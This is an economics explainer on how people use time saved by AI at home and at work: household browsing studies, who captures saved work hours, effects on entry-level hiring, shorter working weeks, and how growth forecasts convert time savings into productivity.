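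Blank and colleagues had a language model sort the 160,000 most visited websites by purpose. Productive sites include those for shopping, studying, job hunting and health information, while leisure sites include those for social media, games and films. Google's search engine counts as productive, Facebook as leisure and YouTube as mixed. The productive group is broader than household production because it includes activities like studying, which people can't hire someone else to do for them.

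A simple comparison of ChatGPT users with everyone else could mislead. A woman who loses her job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more evenings online, but ChatGPT didn't cause the extra evenings. To avoid this problem, Blank and colleagues used browsing habits from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, to calculate the share of each household's browsing time spent on sites such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet, where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five main activities.

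A household that spent its evenings in 2021 on Wikipedia and Quizlet has more use for ChatGPT than one in the same city, with similar ages and income, that spent them on Facebook and weather forecasts. The first household is therefore more likely to start using ChatGPT later. The method uses these earlier browsing habits much as Dinkelman used the slope of the land in South Africa. It is valid only if the habits affect later leisure browsing solely through ChatGPT.

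Households that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Their leisure browsing also grew about 4% more between 2022 and 2024. If those extra users account for the whole 4%, their estimated increase is 151 log points, which means they did about 4.5 times (e^1.51) as much leisure browsing.

The table shows ChatGPT users' browsing time as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. The 95% ranges are calculated from the paper's test statistics.

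| Type of site | Simple comparison with non-users | Estimate based on 2021 habits | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 1.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 9.5 |
| Leisure | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 to 18 |
| Productive, including ChatGPT | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| Mixed | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.2 to 2.6 |

The finding that people shifted toward leisure is more believable than the estimated size of the shift. Leisure sites' share of browsing time rose by 31 percentage points, with significant increases in low-, middle- and high-income households. But the amount of leisure browsing rose significantly only in low-income households, where the estimate implies an increase of more than 90 times.

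The multiples also don't fit together well. In 2021 productive sites took up about 55% of browsing time and mixed sites about 27%, which leaves at most 18% for leisure. If leisure browsing rose to 4.5 times its earlier level and nothing else changed, total browsing would rise to about 1.6 times its earlier level, not 3.5 times. This gap is large, even though averages of percentage changes need not add up exactly.

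The finding that productive time stayed the same is even weaker, since the range runs from a fall of more than half to almost a tripling. In an earlier draft, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025) reported a fall.

The results also depend on how well 2021 browsing habits stand in for ChatGPT use. In the simple comparison, users increased their productive browsing more than their leisure browsing. Many students were still studying at home in 2021, and their browsing may have changed by 2024 because they had left school. Blank and colleagues adjusted for the broad types of sites each household visited and found no difference in trends during the year before ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that this affected the results. But if something else caused just one percentage point of the 4% growth in leisure browsing, the multiple would drop from 4.5 to about 3.

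### From browsing time to efficiency

Productive time did not fall, so the records don't show people shifting time from chores to leisure. Blank and colleagues instead infer ChatGPT's time savings from productive browsing, which grew less than they would have expected.

Rain keeps people indoors, so its effect on browsing indicates how households normally spend extra time online. When rain raised total browsing by 1%, leisure browsing rose by 1.37% and productive browsing by 0.93%, about 68% as much. ChatGPT users' leisure browsing rose by 151 log points, so their productive browsing would be expected to rise by about 102 log points, but it rose by 1.

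Blank and colleagues attribute the missing 101 log points to greater efficiency, which they report as a gain of 176% (e^1.01 ≈ 2.76). For their lower figure, 76%, they assume that ChatGPT also made leisure more efficient, by half as much as it did productive tasks. That would explain part of the rise in leisure. Other assumptions they tried give figures as low as 1%.

Nobody observed what the households produced. Comscore did not count the trips they planned or the forms they filled in, so the model attributes to efficiency a gap that may have other causes. The reported figure is also a "scaled" gain, which is not the same as how much faster people worked. The model's equation is

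(1 − η) × ln(1 + δ) = 0.68 × 1.512 − 0.011 = 1.01

δ is the proportional increase in what a household gets done per minute, and η reflects how much more it chooses to do when tasks become quicker. If η is 0, the household does a fixed amount of work online no matter how fast it gets, and δ is 176%. Under the paper's preferred assumptions, η is about 0.84, so a household that became twice as fast at its online tasks would do about 1.8 times as much and cut the time it spends on them by only 11%.

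With so small a response, only an enormous gain in efficiency could explain the missing time. Solving the equation for δ shows that households would have to get more than 500 times as much done per minute, or about 32 times as much at the lower end of the range, where the scaled gain is 76%. Neither is plausible as an average for shopping, studying and paying bills. The 76% to 176% range is therefore a poor guide to how much time AI saves at home, and it isn't comparable with workplace experiments that timed people on set tasks.

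### Phones, television and early users

The Comscore data also exclude phones. A household that used ChatGPT only on a phone would count as a non-user, and one that moved its streaming from the television to a laptop would appear to have gained leisure time. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* reports that the researchers discourage conclusions about unpaid time as a whole. The estimate describes fairly early users whose habits already suited ChatGPT.

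In *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, Schubert (2026) considers another possible explanation for the increase in leisure, which is that ChatGPT made leisure itself more enjoyable. The browsing records offer some evidence against this. In the half-hour periods when people used ChatGPT, they spent 80% of their browsing time on productive sites, compared with about 55% for similar non-users. Gaming sites were the only leisure category whose share of browsing clearly rose, and a chatbot doesn't help much with most games. But the records don't include what people typed, so they don't show whether anyone was chatting with ChatGPT for fun.

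### Which household tasks people bring to a chatbot

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) classified nearly 15 million interactions with Google's AI tools from two weeks in April 2026. Excluding programmers' direct connections to the model, 13.5% were about work. Leisure was the largest category, at 26.4%, while education made up 20.7% and household activities 11%.

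They then compared Americans' conversations outside work with the American Time Use Survey. Education's share of conversations was 5.8 times its share of people's time. The ratio was nearly three for consumer purchases and almost 20 for government services and civic obligations, still far below the "several orders of magnitude" that Coyle and colleagues describe. For eating and drinking, the share of conversations was about an eighteenth of the share of time.

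Among chores that a household could pay someone else to do, people most often asked chatbots about purchases and household management, such as budgets, bills and grocery lists. They also asked about cooking and cleaning, but mostly to plan the work, which someone still has to do by hand.

A task can account for many chatbot conversations and still offer little time to save. Coyle (2026), in *Unpaid Work in the AI Age*, cites an estimate by the journalist Annie Lowrey that Americans spend six working days a year on government bureaucracy. Even a chatbot that did all of it would save them only about 55 minutes a week.

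Iscenko and colleagues assumed, without measurements, that AI saves 0.5% to 5% of the 17.8 hours a week that the average American spends on household production, or 5 to 53 minutes a week. At $12.02 an hour, savings of that size would be worth $14.9 billion to $149 billion a year. AI may also improve results without saving time, for example by helping someone choose a better health plan in the same hour.

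### When a chatbot replaces a paid service

AI can also give people more unpaid work by helping them do things they would otherwise pay for. Coyle, who advised on Google's study, gives the example of settling a dead parent's estate. A British lawyer might charge £12,000, but chatbots can increasingly do much of the paperwork for free.

Suppose a family would pay a lawyer £12,000 to settle an estate, but the daughter does it herself in 40 hours with a chatbot's help. The family saves £300 for each hour she spends on it. If she values her free time at less than that, she is better off, although she has 40 fewer hours of leisure. GDP falls by the £12,000 fee, but it recovers if the family spends the money on something else and the lawyer finds other clients.

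When a family does something at home that it used to pay for, the effect on labor productivity depends on the service. If the family stops hiring a lawyer who brought in more per hour than the average worker, the country's output per paid hour falls. If the service brought in less than average, output per paid hour rises, even though GDP falls.

Prices can distort the figures further. *AI Dark Output*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, argues that when AI takes over the simplest legal documents, lawyers are left with the harder, more expensive ones. Statisticians who survey legal fees may then record a price increase, and when they adjust lawyers' receipts for it, they will underestimate how much work lawyers still do.

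GDP may also leave out the chatbot. BEA's *Estimating the Impact of "Free" AI Services on Growth and Productivity* explains that the accounts don't consistently record services that companies provide below cost. Economists at the BEA and the Philadelphia Fed have estimated what GDP would be if it included free digital content, but including the chatbot would still leave out the daughter's 40 hours.

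Some household use of AI takes no business away from anyone. A person who could never afford a lawyer can get legal help from AI without reducing GDP. There are also many paid services that a chatbot can't perform. Coyle and colleagues note that services households could provide for themselves grew from about 11% of American payroll jobs in 1990 to 15.7% in 2025. But these include childcare, home healthcare and restaurant work, which involve a lot of physical labor.

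### Why the home evidence points to leisure

At work, an employer can fill saved time with other tasks, but someone who books a vacation at home in ten minutes instead of an hour can stop when she is done. She would also find it hard to get paid work for the other fifty minutes, because few employers pay for a single hour in the evening.

Having no employer does not guarantee more leisure, though. Many American housewives, who also had no employer, used the time that appliances saved to meet higher standards. Some online tasks leave less room for this, since nobody gains much from paying a bill more carefully. Others, such as studying and comparing products, can expand almost without limit.

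The rainfall data also suggest that people don't automatically spend extra browsing time on leisure. Based on how households divided their browsing in 2021, about 31 minutes of an extra hour online on a rainy day would go to productive sites and at most 15 to leisure sites. If ChatGPT users did put nearly all their extra time into leisure, they weren't just doing what people usually do with more time to browse.

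The data are too weak to establish that people aren't using their extra time to learn new skills, a "glass-half-empty" view of the results that Blank describes in Stanford's *AI's big productivity boost?*. Education sites' share of browsing rose by about 5 percentage points among ChatGPT users, though this could be due to chance, and some people now study inside ChatGPT itself.

The study also left out employers' computers and everything people did offline, so it could detect only some uses of saved time. Someone who saved half an hour on a tax form and then cooked dinner, or went back to work on her office laptop, would appear only to have spent less time online.

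## Who decides what happens to saved working time?

The worker often decides first, because she learns about the saving before her employer does. How long she keeps the time depends on how she is paid and how much of her work her employer can see. Employers and customers usually claim a share later, and occasionally a government intervenes.

### Four ways to earn $800

Suppose a translator handles ten documents a week. Each takes her four hours, so she works 40 hours. She earns $800, or $80 a document. Then a new AI tool cuts the time to two hours a document.

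| How she earns her money | At first | Who gains first | After employers or clients adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage of $20 | 20 hours for $400, if she reports her hours honestly | Her employer | 20 documents in 40 hours for $800, or half as many translators |
| Salary of $800 a week | 20 hours of work for $800 | The translator | 20 documents in 40 hours for $800 |
| Employee on $80 a document | 20 hours for $800, or 40 hours for $1,600 | The translator | The rate may drop to $40, so 40 hours for $800 |
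| Self-employed, charging $80 a document | The same, if she can find enough clients | The translator | Fees fall, or clients do the work themselves |

If the translator is paid by the hour and honestly reports her shorter hours, she loses half her pay. She can ask for more documents, or she can work slowly and still report 40 hours, which turns the saved time into leisure on the job. Either way, she has a strong reason not to tell anyone that the work now takes two hours.

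Suppose automation cuts the time a salaried worker needs to finish a document from four hours to two. Her salary stays the same, and she keeps the saved time as long as her employer believes a document takes four hours. If the employer finds out and doubles her workload, the labor cost of a document falls from $80 to $40, and she gains nothing unless she can negotiate a raise.

Payment by output lets the translator choose between more money and more free time, because she now earns $40 an hour. But employers usually set such rates by how long the work takes, and they are likely to notice if she suddenly earns $1,600 a week. If they cut the rate to $40 a document, she has to work 40 hours to earn $800, as she did before, but produces twice as much. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and workers who expect it hold back their output.

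A self-employed translator has no boss to cut her rate, but her clients can use the same AI tools she uses. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared people's uses of ChatGPT with the jobs that clients post on Upwork, a freelance hiring website. OpenAI and Upwork, which wrote the report together, each have a commercial interest in the subject. Over two years from early 2023, postings for content writing, a very common use of ChatGPT, fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Of 63 types of freelance work, 43 fit this pattern, losing share of postings if they were relatively common uses of ChatGPT and gaining share if they were not.

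Freelancers who work with AI may do better. Fixed budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than those for other projects of the same type posted in the same month. But these projects also involved slightly more tasks, and nobody recorded the hours they took, so it is unclear whether freelancers earned more per hour.

Writers' early losses were modest. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

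Large clients can demand a share of the saving. KPMG, one of the world's biggest accounting firms, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on savings from AI or risk losing the work, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). The Hans India's *KPMG Pushes Auditor for Lower Fees* reports that the fee fell by 14% as a result. KPMG's own audit clients could make the same argument.

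### Time that employers can't see

An employer sees when a document arrives but not how long the work took. A translator who used to finish on Friday and now finishes on Wednesday can still deliver on Friday. Her employer may not know that she uses AI. The St. Louis Fed cites a news report that nearly half of American employees use AI tools their employers have banned. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 40% of workers whose employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided tools or training had still used chatbots at work.

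Alexander Bick, one of the economists behind the St. Louis Fed's estimates, expects workers to lose this advantage. "Sooner or later, firms will realize it," he said, and they will then expect more output from anyone who has the tools.

Some evidence supports him. The software company that told its developers to double their output had clearly noticed the saved time. In the Northeastern survey, Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers whose coworkers almost all used AI said their employer now expected more, compared with 25% of workers with only a few coworkers who used it. But workplaces where almost everyone uses AI may also be demanding for other reasons.

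The Danish records fit Bick's view less well. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff to use them, managers knew about the tools, and 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet after two years, employment, pay and recorded hours had changed no differently there than in other workplaces. Managers may still have expected more output, which the records don't measure. But a workplace that got much more from each person would probably need fewer people or sell more, and Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out a change of more than 2% in the total hours of workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

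They suggest two other explanations. Workers may overestimate how much time they save, or may accept unchanged pay because the tools make their work easier. In the second case, the employer knows about the saving and lets workers keep part of it as a kind of benefit.

### More output or fewer staff

Once the employer knows, the decision depends largely on customers. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets this out in a short model. If A is what one worker produces, w is the wage and competition forces firms to pass on all their savings, the price is p = w/A. The number of workers needed is

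L = D(p)/A

where D(p) is the quantity that customers buy at price p. A better tool raises A, so each unit needs less labor, but it also lowers the price, so customers buy more. The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If it is above one, employment grows, and if it is below one, employment shrinks.

Suppose a firm has 100 translators who produce 1,000 documents a week in 4,000 hours. AI halves the labor per document, and the price halves too. If sales rise by 20%, the 1,200 documents take 2,400 hours, so the firm needs only 60 translators. If sales rise by 150%, the 2,500 documents take 5,000 hours, so it needs 125. The price elasticity of demand is about 0.26 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Sales have to double for the firm to need all 100 translators.

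In practice, demand must be even more elastic for the firm to keep all its translators, because firms also pay for offices, software, sales staff and other things. Suppose translators' pay makes up half of the firm's costs. Halving the labor per translation then lowers the price by only 25%. With the same elasticity of 1.3, sales rise by about 45% instead of 150%, and the firm needs 73 translators. Keeping all 100 would require an elasticity of about 2.4.

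Bessen applied the model to three American industries. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills took on more workers. Much later, further gains in productivity mostly reduced employment because, by his rough estimates, demand had become less responsive to price.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
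|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

When cloth was expensive, people bought it mostly for clothes. As it became cheaper, they found more uses for it, such as curtains, until most had as much as they wanted. AI will therefore affect employment differently in a market where many people still can't afford the service than in one where nearly everyone already has enough. Bessen's model also assumes that the technology helps people do their work. If AI does the whole job, higher demand doesn't bring back any workers.

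A single firm can do better than its industry because it can lower its price first and take customers from its rivals. This could explain why firms that adopt AI sometimes keep all their staff. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, found that AI raised labor productivity by 4% at European firms without reducing their employment, at least in the short run. AI News reports that executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. A little over half of the gain would then go into output and the rest into lower employment.

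### Has AI already cut hiring of young workers?

An employer that needs fewer people can hire less instead of dismissing staff, in which case the people who lose out have never worked there.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations with the highest AI exposure and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15% gap a year earlier. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and there was no comparable gap among older workers.

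Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't say that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that different occupations require, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, not to help with them. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found a relative decline of about 16% in US administrative records, after subtracting the change among older workers.

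Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in early-career jobs in Denmark, but it was no steeper at workplaces that had adopted chatbots. Young workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, and the data rule out an effect larger than a third of a percentage point at those workplaces. Adoption therefore explains at most 0.14 points, or roughly a quarter of the decline.

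The Danish comparison could miss some of AI's effects. Firms may have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work, even if they hadn't adopted it yet. Many employees at the comparison workplaces were also using chatbots. The records stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents became common at work.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), a newer American study, avoids some of these problems. It covers 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub to manage their code. Each firm reviewed its GitHub contract on a schedule set before the coding assistant GitHub Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023. A review was a convenient time to buy Copilot, and a year after their reviews, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have bought it than firms still waiting for theirs. The timing of the reviews was unrelated to how fast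 a firm was growing, so later differences in hiring are probably due to Copilot.

Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot cut technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39 at the average firm. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while firms hired as many experienced engineers as before. Firms did not dismiss more people, and their total technical staff did not shrink within the year. The reviews had no effect on hiring before Copilot existed, or on hiring of accountants, which makes other explanations less likely. (Microsoft, where Dillon works, owns GitHub and sells Copilot.)

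This is the best evidence so far that AI has reduced some entry-level hiring, but AI may not have caused the whole 19% gap. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to a wider slump in those occupations. The evidence is also compatible with the Danish result, which covers chatbots in 11 occupations, including teaching, because the American decline was concentrated among junior coders.

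Young people who miss out on these jobs may find others. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. A graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a shop counts as employed.

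### Four-day weeks by agreement

Some employers deliberately give saved time back to workers. The largest trial so far covered 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries (Fan, Schor and colleagues, *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being*, 2025). Each organization first reorganized its work to make it more efficient, then moved to a four-day week for six months without cutting pay. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and health improved.

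The four-day week trials cut the average week by less than a full working day, from 39.2 hours to 34.0, or 13%, while hours stayed flat at the comparison companies, according to soon.works' *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?* Only 82% of the organizations offered a standard four-day week.

If output did not fall, people produced about 15% more per hour and took the whole gain as time off, a reinvestment share of zero. But the trial measured how employees felt, not how much their organizations produced. Fan told Scientific American, in *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, that she had worried people would rush to fit five days' work into four, but their stress fell.

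The trial's main weakness is that the organizations chose to take part. They were already interested in a four-day week, as HealthDay reported, and may have treated their staff better to begin with. Managers who doubted that their firm could do the same work in less time had no reason to volunteer. The trial therefore shows what can happen when employers expect a four-day week to work, but it is poor evidence of what would happen if a law required one.

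The comparison group was also small, with 12 companies, according to Common Dreams' *Largest Trial Yet Finds Four-Day Workweek Boosts Worker Well-Being*. The article reports that the campaign group 4 Day Week Global invited the researchers to study the trials. Employees knew what the trial was testing, and many must have hoped to keep their extra day off, which could have influenced their answers. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File* shows that the journal first rejected the paper and reconsidered it after an appeal.

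### Shorter weeks by law

France tried to shorten everyone's working week through laws passed in 1998 and 2000. They lowered the legal week from 39 hours to 35, first for firms with more than 20 employees and from 2002 for smaller ones. Overtime begins after the legal week, so people could still work longer at a higher hourly cost. The government hoped that firms would hire more people to cover the missing hours, and it cut their payroll taxes to help. To produce as much in 35 hours as in 39, each worker would have had to produce about 11% more per hour.

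The economists Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer tested whether France's 35-hour week created jobs in *Using Alsace-Moselle Local Laws* (2009). The reform was less strict in Alsace-Moselle for historical reasons, as Germany had ruled the region until 1918. If shorter weeks created jobs, employment should have grown faster in the rest of France, but they found no significant difference. French workers gained time off, but the law doesn't seem to have spread the work among more people.

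Some recent proposals would use gains from AI to shorten working hours. In an October 2025 report on AI and jobs, US senator Bernie Sanders called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. His earlier bill would have gradually lowered the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested that employers and unions try a 32-hour week with pay and output unchanged. Spain's government proposed a smaller cut, from 40 hours to 37.5, which it justified by past productivity growth rather than AI. The Spanish parliament rejected it in September 2025 after employers objected to the cost, especially for small firms.

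Opponents of Sanders's bill argued that firms would have to hire extra staff to do the same work and would pass the cost on to customers. Current time savings give this argument some support. In a 32-hour week, an AI user with the average saving of 2.2 hours would produce about 85% of what she used to, for the same pay. To produce as much as before, she would have to work 25% faster than she did without AI, and most workers' time savings are far too small for that.

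Competition is a problem even where the savings are large. The firm whose sales rose by 20% could keep all 100 translators on a 24-hour week at $800 each, but it would pay $67 in wages per document. A rival that dismissed 40 translators and kept the rest on a 40-hour week would pay $40. A law that covers both firms removes the rival's advantage, but not that of a competitor abroad.

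## How do growth and employment forecasts treat saved time?

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on growth count every saved hour as an extra hour of production. If workers use half of that time for breaks or a slower pace, the predicted gain in output falls by about half. Employment forecasts have a similar problem, because the same drop in total working hours can mean a shorter week for everyone or job losses for some.

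### Multiplying tasks by savings

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu set out the usual method in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), using a version of Hulten's theorem (1978). If a group of tasks accounts for 10% of the economy's costs and a new tool makes those tasks 20% cheaper, the economy can produce about 2% more with the same people and machines. Economists call this a rise in total factor productivity, meaning growth in output that more labor or capital doesn't explain.

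Acemoglu multiplied four estimates: the share of tasks generative AI could do or help with (about 19.9%), the share of those tasks for which firms would find it worth using within ten years (about 23%), the reduction in labor costs on each such task (about 27%), and labor's share of costs (about 57%).

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

The result is a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, and the published paper puts the ceiling at 0.66%.

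Acemoglu's calculation implicitly sets the reinvestment share at 100%, although none of the four numbers is a reinvestment share. He estimates the gain from "what fraction of tasks are impacted and average task-level cost savings", and the 27% comes from studies of how much faster people work with AI. Faster work lowers an employer's costs only if the employer gets more work done or pays for fewer hours. A clerk who finishes early and reads the news costs as much as before. For GDP to grow, any hours the employer stops paying for must also go into producing something else.

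*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats the multiplication with results from its experiments with newer models on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Multiplying a 19.9% share of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1% and a labor share of 57% gives a gain of about 20% over ten years.

Most of the difference from Acemoglu's figure comes from two choices. The newer calculation leaves out the share of tasks that firms would find worth automating, and it uses a gain in speed where Acemoglu used a saving in cost, which cannot exceed 100%. Someone who becomes 175.1% more productive finishes a task in 1/2.751 of the time, a saving of about 64%. Using 64% gives a gain of about 7%, or more if firms do more of the work whose cost has fallen. Also applying Acemoglu's 23% for the share of tasks worth automating lowers the gain to 1.7%.

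*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, applies Acemoglu's framework to a wider range of occupations. It projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Its estimates of cost savings draw partly on results at businesses that had adopted AI. Those results already exclude on-the-job leisure, because a firm doesn't record lower costs when its staff spend the saved time chatting.

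Official forecasters mostly work from past trends. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, bases its long-run outlook on past growth in measured output, hours and capital. Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, cites the CBO's February 2026 projections as evidence that the agency also doubts AI will cause a massive surge in productivity. A forecast based on past trends doesn't need to assume a reinvestment share (the share of saved time that goes back into work), because time that workers kept for themselves never added to measured output. A forecaster who adds a separate effect for AI does need to consider that share.

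### From a survey or a chat log to a growth rate

The St. Louis Fed economists used hours rather than tasks to convert a 1.4% time saving into a 1.1% productivity gain. Standard production models weight hours by wages, treating a better-paid hour as more labor, and AI users tend to earn more than other workers. If users earn 15% more than average, the saving is equivalent to about 1.6% more labor. The amount of machines and buildings stays the same, so if labor earns two thirds of national income, output rises by two thirds of 1.6%, or about 1.1%.

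This estimate also assumes that all saved time goes back into work, though the economists warned that on-the-job leisure "would increase welfare but not productivity". If the same conversion from saved time to productivity still holds, the 2.17% time saving in the second quarter of 2026 implies a productivity gain of about 1.7%.

In November 2025, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used 100,000 conversations with Claude to estimate how much AI could raise US labor productivity growth. They had Claude judge how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. The average time saving was about 80%. They weighted the savings by each task's share of working time and concluded that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for a decade if the whole economy adopted it. Their method does not account for saved time that workers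 keep for themselves.

The weights are also uncertain. Tamkin and McCrory got them by asking a language model how much time workers spend on each task. According to *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), Tamkin and McCrory checked these answers only for consistency across versions of the prompt. They also compared the estimated length of some individual tasks with human judgments, but the length of a task doesn't show how much time workers spend on it. A novelist may need ten hours to write a chapter but write for only two hours a day.

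Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used a language model, but asked it only which of two tasks takes longer. They combined its answers with survey data on how often workers do each task and required each occupation's tasks to fill a normal workday. By an earlier method, AI could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, but those tasks, such as keeping treatment records, take up only 16% of the working day. Weighting tasks by time lowered estimated AI exposure in most occupations but raised it in the most exposed ones. It also changed 11 of the 25 entries on the list of most exposed occupations.

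Converting the estimates to percentage points of growth a year makes them easier to compare.

| Estimate | Where the saving comes from | Added growth per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Studies of how fast people work with AI | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Studies of tasks and results at businesses | 0.15 |
| St. Louis Fed survey, late 2024 to mid-2026 | Workers' own estimates | 0.4 |
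| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | Experiments, projected forward | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | A language model's reading of conversations | 1.8 |

Some rows report total factor productivity and others labor productivity. The two can differ by a factor of about 1.5, which is small compared with the gap between the top and bottom rows. If workers take half the saved time as leisure on the job, every figure except Penn Wharton's should fall by about half, and Penn Wharton's should fall by less.

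### A formula for the reinvestment share

Suppose output depends only on labor. A worker has H hours of work a week, and a new tool saves a share s of them, so she can do the same work in (1 − s)H hours. She puts a share r of the saved time back into production, which is rsH hours. In each of these she produces 1/(1 − s) times as much as she used to, because the tool also helps with the extra work. Her output therefore rises by

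r × s/(1 − s)

The table applies this to a 40-hour week and a saving of 2%, or 48 minutes. The third column assumes that her employer stops paying for the time she doesn't reinvest, and the fourth that she still spends it at work.

| Reinvestment share, r | Output | Output per paid hour, if she goes home | Output per paid hour, if she stays at work | Time she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.04% | +2.04% | +2.04% | 0 minutes |
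| 0.4 | +0.82% | +2.04% | +0.82% | 29 minutes |
| 0 | 0 | +2.04% | 0 | 48 minutes |

If she goes home, labor productivity rises by 2.04% regardless of r. If r is 0.4, she produces 0.82% more in 39.52 paid hours instead of 40. The results are the same if a firm uses the saved time to employ fewer people, because their hours also leave the payroll. A forecast of labor productivity can therefore be right while a forecast of GDP from the same model is far too high. If she stays at her desk instead, both forecasts are too high by the same amount.

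The right value of r depends on the setting. The clinicians with AI scribes put about half of their saved time into seeing more patients. Over the long run, people have taken roughly 80% of productivity gains as output and 20% as shorter hours. The diaries of remote workers suggest that little or none of their saved commuting time became paid work. If r for AI is near the clinicians' 50% and the rest is on-the-job leisure, the survey's 2.17% of hours implies an output gain of about 0.85%, not 1.7%.

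The St. Louis Fed economists divide the time saved by the hours people actually worked, not by the hours they would have worked without AI. That ratio already equals s/(1 − s), so a forecaster using it in the formula should multiply it by r alone. The difference between s and s/(1 − s) hardly matters when s is 2%, but if AI halves the time a job takes, s is 50% and s/(1 − s) is 100%.

Correcting the 1.7% for leisure could also subtract the same leisure twice. Respondents who count their breaks as working hours may already have left out their idle time, and if most people answer that way, the 1.7% needs no correction.

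### An extra hour may produce less than an average one

The formula also assumes that a reinvested hour is as productive as any other. For example, suppose a consultant has ten clients, each of whom needs two hours of report writing and two hours of meetings a week. AI cuts the writing time by 4%, which saves her 48 minutes a week. A new client would take 3.92 hours, so she can take on about a fifth of one, and her output rises by the expected 2.04%. But this works only if she can split the saved time between writing and meetings. If her clients' calendars are full and she spends all 48 minutes writing, her output doesn't rise, because a new client would need meetings too.

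The GitHub developers had the same problem when they wrote far more code than they could test and release. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes how Jones and Tonetti include this problem in a model of long-run growth. In their model, AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones that improve slowly hold back the rest. Jones calls these "weak links". However, in a model by Davidson and colleagues, which the same paper also describes, growth can still accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, provided that AI takes over tasks fast enough. Their argument concerns automation of most of the economy, not an employee with 48 spare minutes.

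People also tend to do their most valuable work first. If a manager already writes the reports her boss needs, an extra report is probably one that nobody had asked for. To allow for this, we can multiply the formula by v, the value of a reinvested hour relative to an average one:

r × v × s/(1 − s)

With r at 0.4 and v at 0.5, a 2% saving raises output by 0.41%. The technical workers whom METR surveyed gave answers that suggest v may be low. By the median answers, AI raised their speed by 200% but the value of their work by only 40% to 100%, so the extra work was worth between a fifth and a half as much as the rest. (This assumes they reinvested all the time they saved. If they kept some of it, v was higher.)

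A reinvested hour can also be worth more than average, as when a doctor spends ten fewer minutes typing and ten more treating a patient. Across the whole economy, though, firms have to find buyers for the extra output, often at lower prices, which tends to push v down.

### What the kept time is worth

GDP leaves out the 29 minutes the worker keeps when r is 0.4, but she presumably values them. Economists commonly value an hour of leisure at the after-tax wage, because people who can choose their hours stop working when another hour's take-home pay is no longer worth the time. Esposito and Zhang use the same condition without taxes in their model, and they value the unpaid hours of people starting businesses at what those hours could have earned elsewhere.

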